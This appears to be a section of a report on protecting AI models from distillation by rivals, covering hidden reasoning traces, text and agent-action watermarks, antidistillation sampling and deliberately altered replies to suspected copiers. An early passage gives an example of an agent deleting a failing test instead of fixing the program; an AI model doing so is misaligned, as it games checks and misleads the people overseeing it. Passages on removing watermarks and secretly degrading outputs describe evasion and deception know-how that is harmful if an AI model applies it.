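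The more serious drawback is that customers can't see why an agent acted as it did. They still pay for the hidden text, since Anthropic bills for every token of reasoning, shown or not. O'Shei argues that people who run agents need the full trace because it often contains the first sign that a job is going wrong. An agent in the library job might decide to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. Someone reading its reasoning could stop it in time, but the log would show the deletion only afterwards. A summary might mention the plan, or it might only describe the agent as resolving the remaining test failures.

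O'Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, so a customer who could read all of it might still miss a problem. Customers can also require approval before an agent deletes files or sends messages. These precautions limit the damage but don't explain what went wrong. The provider can still read the reasoning, so customers have to rely on the company that sold them the agent to investigate its mistakes.

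The checks on context make this problem harder to get around, but they didn't create it, because providers were already encrypting or summarising reasoning. Dropping the checks would make developers' work easier without letting customers see any more of the reasoning.

### What the actions still reveal

Hiding a model's reasoning should protect an ability best when the final answer reveals little about how the model reached it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter copy on answers from Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B had its separate reasoning stage turned off, so it wrote its reasoning in the visible answer. The defence removed that reasoning before the copier saw the answer.

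| Test | Original, full answers | Original, working removed | Copy, full answers | Copy, working removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 78.4% | 12.6% | 67.8% | 31.4% |
| Short Python functions (HumanEval+) | 98.8% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 93.9% |

Jiang concludes that the defence protects mathematical ability but ruins the service for honest customers. However, deleting the working after the model has finished shouldn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The fall to 12.6% suggests that the deletion often also removed or garbled the answer. The copy would then have trained on many unusable answers, which could explain why it ended up much worse at mathematics than the model it started from. A provider that hides reasoning without damaging the answers would probably harm its customers less, and get less protection, than these figures suggest.

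The result for code is easier to believe. Removing the explanations didn't make the copy any worse, which Jiang attributes to a program already containing the logic of its solution. Reasoning seems to matter more in long repairs, where the agent has to investigate before it writes anything. In Anthropic's experiment, the gap was 8.6 points. But an agent's log records much of that investigation, including the files it opened, the tests it ran and the patches it withdrew. Kopiczko's small copies improved after training on such actions alone.

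A provider can encrypt reasoning because only its own models need to read it. It can't do the same with commands that run on the customer's computer, because that computer has to carry them out and the customer can record them. To hide the commands too, the provider would have to run the whole job on its own machines and either return only the finished work or show a redacted log. Customers would then find it even harder to check what the agent had done.

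## Watermarks and deliberately altered outputs

A provider that has to show customers what its agent writes and does can still change the output slightly first. Some changes to the output leave a recognisable trace in a model trained on it. Investigators could use such a trace in the Chinese cases, where the providers' logs show who sent the queries but not what happened to the replies. Other changes are meant to make the output less useful for training.

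### A mark in the choice of words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known text watermark. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount. The lists change from token to token, so the text doesn't favour the same words throughout. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a provider can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model.

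If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green at each step, unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones. The test measures how far the actual count, $g$, exceeds that number:

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07, so the z-score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score this high.

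The mark works only where several next words are plausible. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, adding 2 to the green word's score raises its probability from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts at 99%, the same bonus raises the green word only from 1% to about 7%. A bigger bonus would leave a stronger mark, but it would also make the model choose worse words more often.

### Traces in the copy

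Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model can pick up this watermark from its training data. They had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on them, varying the share of the text that carried the watermark.

The ordinary watermark test works poorly on the copy's output. The copy has learned to prefer green words only when they follow word sequences that appeared in the marked text, and most of its output contains other sequences. Sander and colleagues therefore steered the copy towards familiar sequences and scored hundreds of thousands of tokens. When they had the copy's weights, they fed it marked text and checked which token it predicted at each point. Otherwise, they prompted it with the original's instructions and scored its answers.

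The last column below gives the p-value, the probability that a model never trained on marked text would show a signal at least as strong.

| Access to the copy | Provider has the outputs the copier used | Share of fine-tuning text that was marked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

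Several of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which makes the test easier. Linking accounts to a laboratory would also help. When 5% of the text was marked and the weights were available, the p-value was around 10⁻⁶ if the copier's data made up 0.1% of the records tested, and below 10⁻³⁰ if it made up 10%.

The test can also produce strong false positives. When the researchers didn't exclude repeated word sequences and ones already present in the prompt, they got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰, using answers alone, for models that had not been trained on marked text. These models were partly repeating green words from the prompts, and the test counted the repeats as a preference for green words. With the repeats excluded, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

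Even a reliable watermark detection shows only that a model trained on marked text, not how its developer got that text. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1's base model trained on web pages containing other systems' writing, and a watermark in those pages could leave a trace in a model even if its developer never used fraudulent accounts. To show how the developer got the text, a provider would need to combine the trace with its logs or use a separate watermark key for suspected accounts.

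### Whether the trace survives

Copying weakens a watermark but doesn't necessarily erase it. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), the watermark's z-score fell from about 20 in the original model's text to about 6 in the output of a model trained on that text, still above the paper's detection threshold of 4. *MarkTune* (2025) builds the watermark into the original's weights. Its test detected the watermark in 98.2% of the original's marked texts and 91.6% of texts from a copy of the same size. However, that copy learned from the original's token probabilities, which closed providers rarely reveal in full, and the experiment didn't cover smaller copies.

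How well a copy inherits the watermark depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter copy on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs. They tested the green-list mark and SynthID-Text, a watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. The table gives typical p-values from a million tokens of the copy's output.

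| Preceding tokens used | Green-list mark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁸⁸⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The copy can learn a watermark rule that depends on one preceding token because the rule appears often in the training text. Rules that depend on three preceding tokens are far more numerous, so each appears too rarely for the copy to learn it.

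Pan and colleagues then tried to remove the inherited marks. Ordinary paraphrasing of the training text weakened the strongest green-list marks but didn't eliminate them. Two other methods estimated the watermark's rules and then counteracted them, one in the training text and the other in the finished copy's output. Both reduced the signal to the level of unmarked models in every setting, and the second did not make the copy noticeably worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

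Simple watermarking rules are the easiest for a copy to learn, but they are also the easiest for a copier to work out. Pan and colleagues found that watermarks can also interfere with each other when a copy learns from several marked models, and the US agencies accuse Moonshot of drawing on more than a dozen models. A less careful copier may still leave a trace. When Sander and colleagues only fine-tuned a marked copy again on human-written text, the p-value for detecting the watermark rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

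### Secret responses in policies and classifiers

A game-playing policy writes no text, so its owner has to put the watermark in its actions. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) did this in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a policy on both CartPole, a pole-balancing game, and an artificial game with four states that never arise in normal play, such as a cart beyond the end of its track. The right move in each state led to the next in an endless loop, and a wrong move ended the game.

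The marked policy scored the maximum of 500 in both games. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 at CartPole but averaged 1.4 to 2.8 in the secret game. An owner could therefore recognise a stolen file of weights. But Chen and colleagues found that a copy trained on recordings of normal play doesn't learn such a mark. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers with secret responses to unusual inputs.

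*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) was an early attempt to solve this problem for classifiers. Its method trains the original model on marked and ordinary inputs together, so that the model relies on shared features for both. A copier who learns the ordinary task should then also learn the mark, and removing the mark should make the copy less accurate. Later watermarks for agents similarly use behaviour that the copier wants to learn anyway.

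### Choosing between equally good actions

Text watermarks transfer poorly to language-model agents. An, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* that an agent writes a tool call in many tokens, and that favouring the watermark's "green" tokens mostly changes the wording, not which tool the agent calls. They also cite a survey in which 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed only the agent's final actions and hid the text behind them. Someone who copies an agent without seeing that text won't reproduce a watermark in it.

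Newer schemes put the watermark in the agent's choice of actions. In an example from *Agent Guide* (2025), a social-media agent has a 40% chance of bookmarking a post, 30% of tagging it and 30% of liking it. In each round, the scheme uses a secret key to select some of these options and makes them more likely. The scheme in *On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead biases the agent towards particular sequences of tool calls among those that achieve the same result.

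An agent's log contains far fewer such choices than its text. Suppose that ten of the 36 steps in a software repair offer two equally good actions, such as searching the code before or after running the tests, and that the other steps offer no choice. Even if the agent follows the key all ten times, z is only (10 − 5)/√2.5, or 3.2, compared with 4.2 for 200 words of which 65% were green. If it follows the key 65% of the time, the provider must pool 20 repairs to get the 200 choices needed to reach 4.2.

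The same shortage limits how much information a mark can carry. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a choice among $n$ equally likely options can encode about $\log_2 n$ bits, so two options give one bit, four give two, and there are none where the agent is certain what to do. Giving each of a million customers a separate mark takes 20 bits, which would use every choice in two of these repairs. The method doesn't change the overall probability of each action, so it shouldn't make the agent worse at its job.

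That advantage may be a weakness against copying. Choices made with the secret key look random to an outsider, so a copy may learn only the usual mixture of actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, argue that copies smooth out marks in action probabilities as if they were noise. They studied systems in which a central agent assigns each part of a job to one of several specialised agents. Their scheme scores the specialists, uses the key to choose between those that are about equally suitable, and adds no mark when one is clearly best. They report that copies of the central agent keep the mark, and that they could verify ownership with up to 90% of the log missing.

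### Extra actions

A dataset's owner can also add harmless actions to the recorded runs. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, marked 5% of the runs in collections of 1,000 to 2,000. In some software runs, they added a secret phrase to the task description and a step in which the agent lists a folder's contents after creating a file. An agent trained on these runs should list the contents more often when a task description contains the phrase.

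They placed the mark between actions because models are most uncertain when choosing what to do next. Once a model has begun a command, the rest is highly predictable, so a mark inside the command would have to work against the model's confident predictions. An adapted code watermark that changed the form of commands was close to useless, at least partly for this reason.

To test a suspect agent, the owner compares how often it makes the check with and without the phrase. According to the researchers' formula, if the phrase raises the rate from 10% to 50%, the owner needs 15 trials to catch 95% of marked agents while wrongly accusing 1% of innocent ones. If the phrase raises the rate only to 30%, the owner needs 53 trials. In the experiments, the mark hardly affected task success. A 7-billion-parameter agent solved 13.0% of software repair tasks without the mark and 12.3% or 12.7% with it,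 depending on the type of extra action.

Detection was less dependable. When the mark was a check after file creation, the test ranked a marked agent above an unmarked one 94% of the time. Paraphrasing the training runs cut this to 56%, barely better than guessing, though marks on other tasks mostly survived. Agents with 3 billion parameters also learned the marks poorly on software tasks.

The scheme suits dataset publishers better than providers who sell access to an agent. A customer who copies the agent writes the task descriptions and keeps their own record of them, so the provider can't put a secret phrase in them.

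### Making the record worse to train on

Even a perfect watermark only gives the provider evidence of copying. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method meant to spoil the copy. It changes a model's written reasoning so that the answer usually stays correct, but another model trained on that reasoning learns little or gets worse.

The provider doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, called the proxy. The original then picks each token $x$, given the text so far $h$, with a probability proportional to

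$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{original}}(x\mid h)+\lambda\,\Delta(x\mid h)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. $\Delta$ estimates the harm to the proxy from training on the token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that harm. At $\lambda=0$ the original writes normally.

Calculating $\Delta$ by training the proxy on every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second version of the proxy whose weights they have shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. They then compare how likely each version finds the token:

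$$\Delta(x\mid h)\approx\frac{\log p_{\text{worse proxy}}(x\mid h)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid h)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. If the worse version favours a token, training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction. The provider builds both versions once and runs them alongside the original.

In this invented example, $\tau$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

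| Token | Original's probability | Δ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful next step | 60.0% | −1 | 35.6% |
| Acceptable but unhelpful to a student | 39.9% | +1 | 64.3% |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | +1 | 0.2% |

The nonsense token stays rare because the original assigns it such a low probability. With a larger $\lambda$, the original outputs more bad tokens and makes more mistakes.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter original and a copy and proxy from different model families. The original could still answer 70% of the mathematics questions correctly when training on its reasoning made the copy worse than it had been before. Making the original's word choices more random did the same damage to the copy only when the original's accuracy fell to 20%. The original's loss of accuracy is still large. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean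 to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a drop of roughly 40% in the copy's accuracy comes with a 20% drop in the original's.

Checking only whether the answers are correct can also miss damage to the explanation. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the defended model sometimes switched languages partway through its reasoning on an English question. Such damage would stop customers from using the reasoning to check the answer.

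### Testing against a copier who adapts

The original evaluation assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answers. Libon and colleagues repeated it with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics questions, but let the copier adapt. A simple clean-up of the collected text, with no extra queries, made training worthwhile again at every setting where the model being copied kept at least 70% accuracy. With twice as many queries as questions, the copier recovered nearly all the lost benefit at the three weakest of five settings. When the copier sent more queries and also used an extra input option, which some providers offer but Anthropic has withdrawn from recent models, it recovered almost all the benefit at all five settings.

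Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can't be called effective unless its evaluation states how many queries the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and what the interface lets it enter and see. They also suggest allowing the copier at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs on average to get a correct answer. If the defended model is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, that is about 1.4 attempts.

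*The Distillation Game* (2026) also found antidistillation sampling substantially weaker against a copier who adapts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail once the copy is also trained with reinforcement learning, which the accused laboratories use anyway. Sun and colleagues tested a different defence on their copied judges. It retrains the original's last layer to mislead a proxy, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in the test with Qwen3-1.7B.

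These experiments used small models, and a provider could improve its defence once it knew about the attacks. But a defence that works only on careless copiers won't do much against a laboratory with engineers assigned to copying. Libon and colleagues warn that such a defence could create a "false sense of security" and draw effort away from better protection.

### Altered answers for suspected copiers

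The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI tells American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Altering only suspects' responses spares most customers any loss of quality. Some companies may already use related methods. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed a feature that inserts descriptions of fake tools into sessions, presumably to contaminate copiers' records.

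The approach needs a detector that catches most of the copying. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style of the original's answers to make them worse training material. The defence markedly weakened the copy only when at least 75% of the copy's training answers were altered. At 50% or less, the copy did about as well as one trained on normal answers. If those proportions hold more widely, a laboratory that takes only half its training data from another company could largely escape the effect, even if that company altered every reply.

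Copiers may also detect subtle changes. The advisory reports that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A copier with thousands of answers can compare them and throw out the bad ones, but an honest customer who gets one bad answer may simply use it.

Altered outputs could do real damage to an agent's customer. A slightly worse patch, for example, might pass every test and still put a fault in the customer's product. *Antidistillation is Cheap* leaves the harm to wrongly suspected users for later work. Innocent people can also be hurt when the suspicion is correct. Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, so altered replies would have gone to people who might not have known that Claude was involved.

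The advisory's recommendation is open to the same objection that led Anthropic to abandon hidden degradation in Fable 5. Disclosing a safeguard alerts copiers, but those who run quality checks would probably detect a hidden one anyway.

A provider that wants to act secretly could watermark suspected traffic instead, since a wrongly suspected customer would still get a usable answer. But the copier would also get usable answers. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, copies trained entirely on marked text averaged 15.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 15.8% for copies trained on unmarked text.
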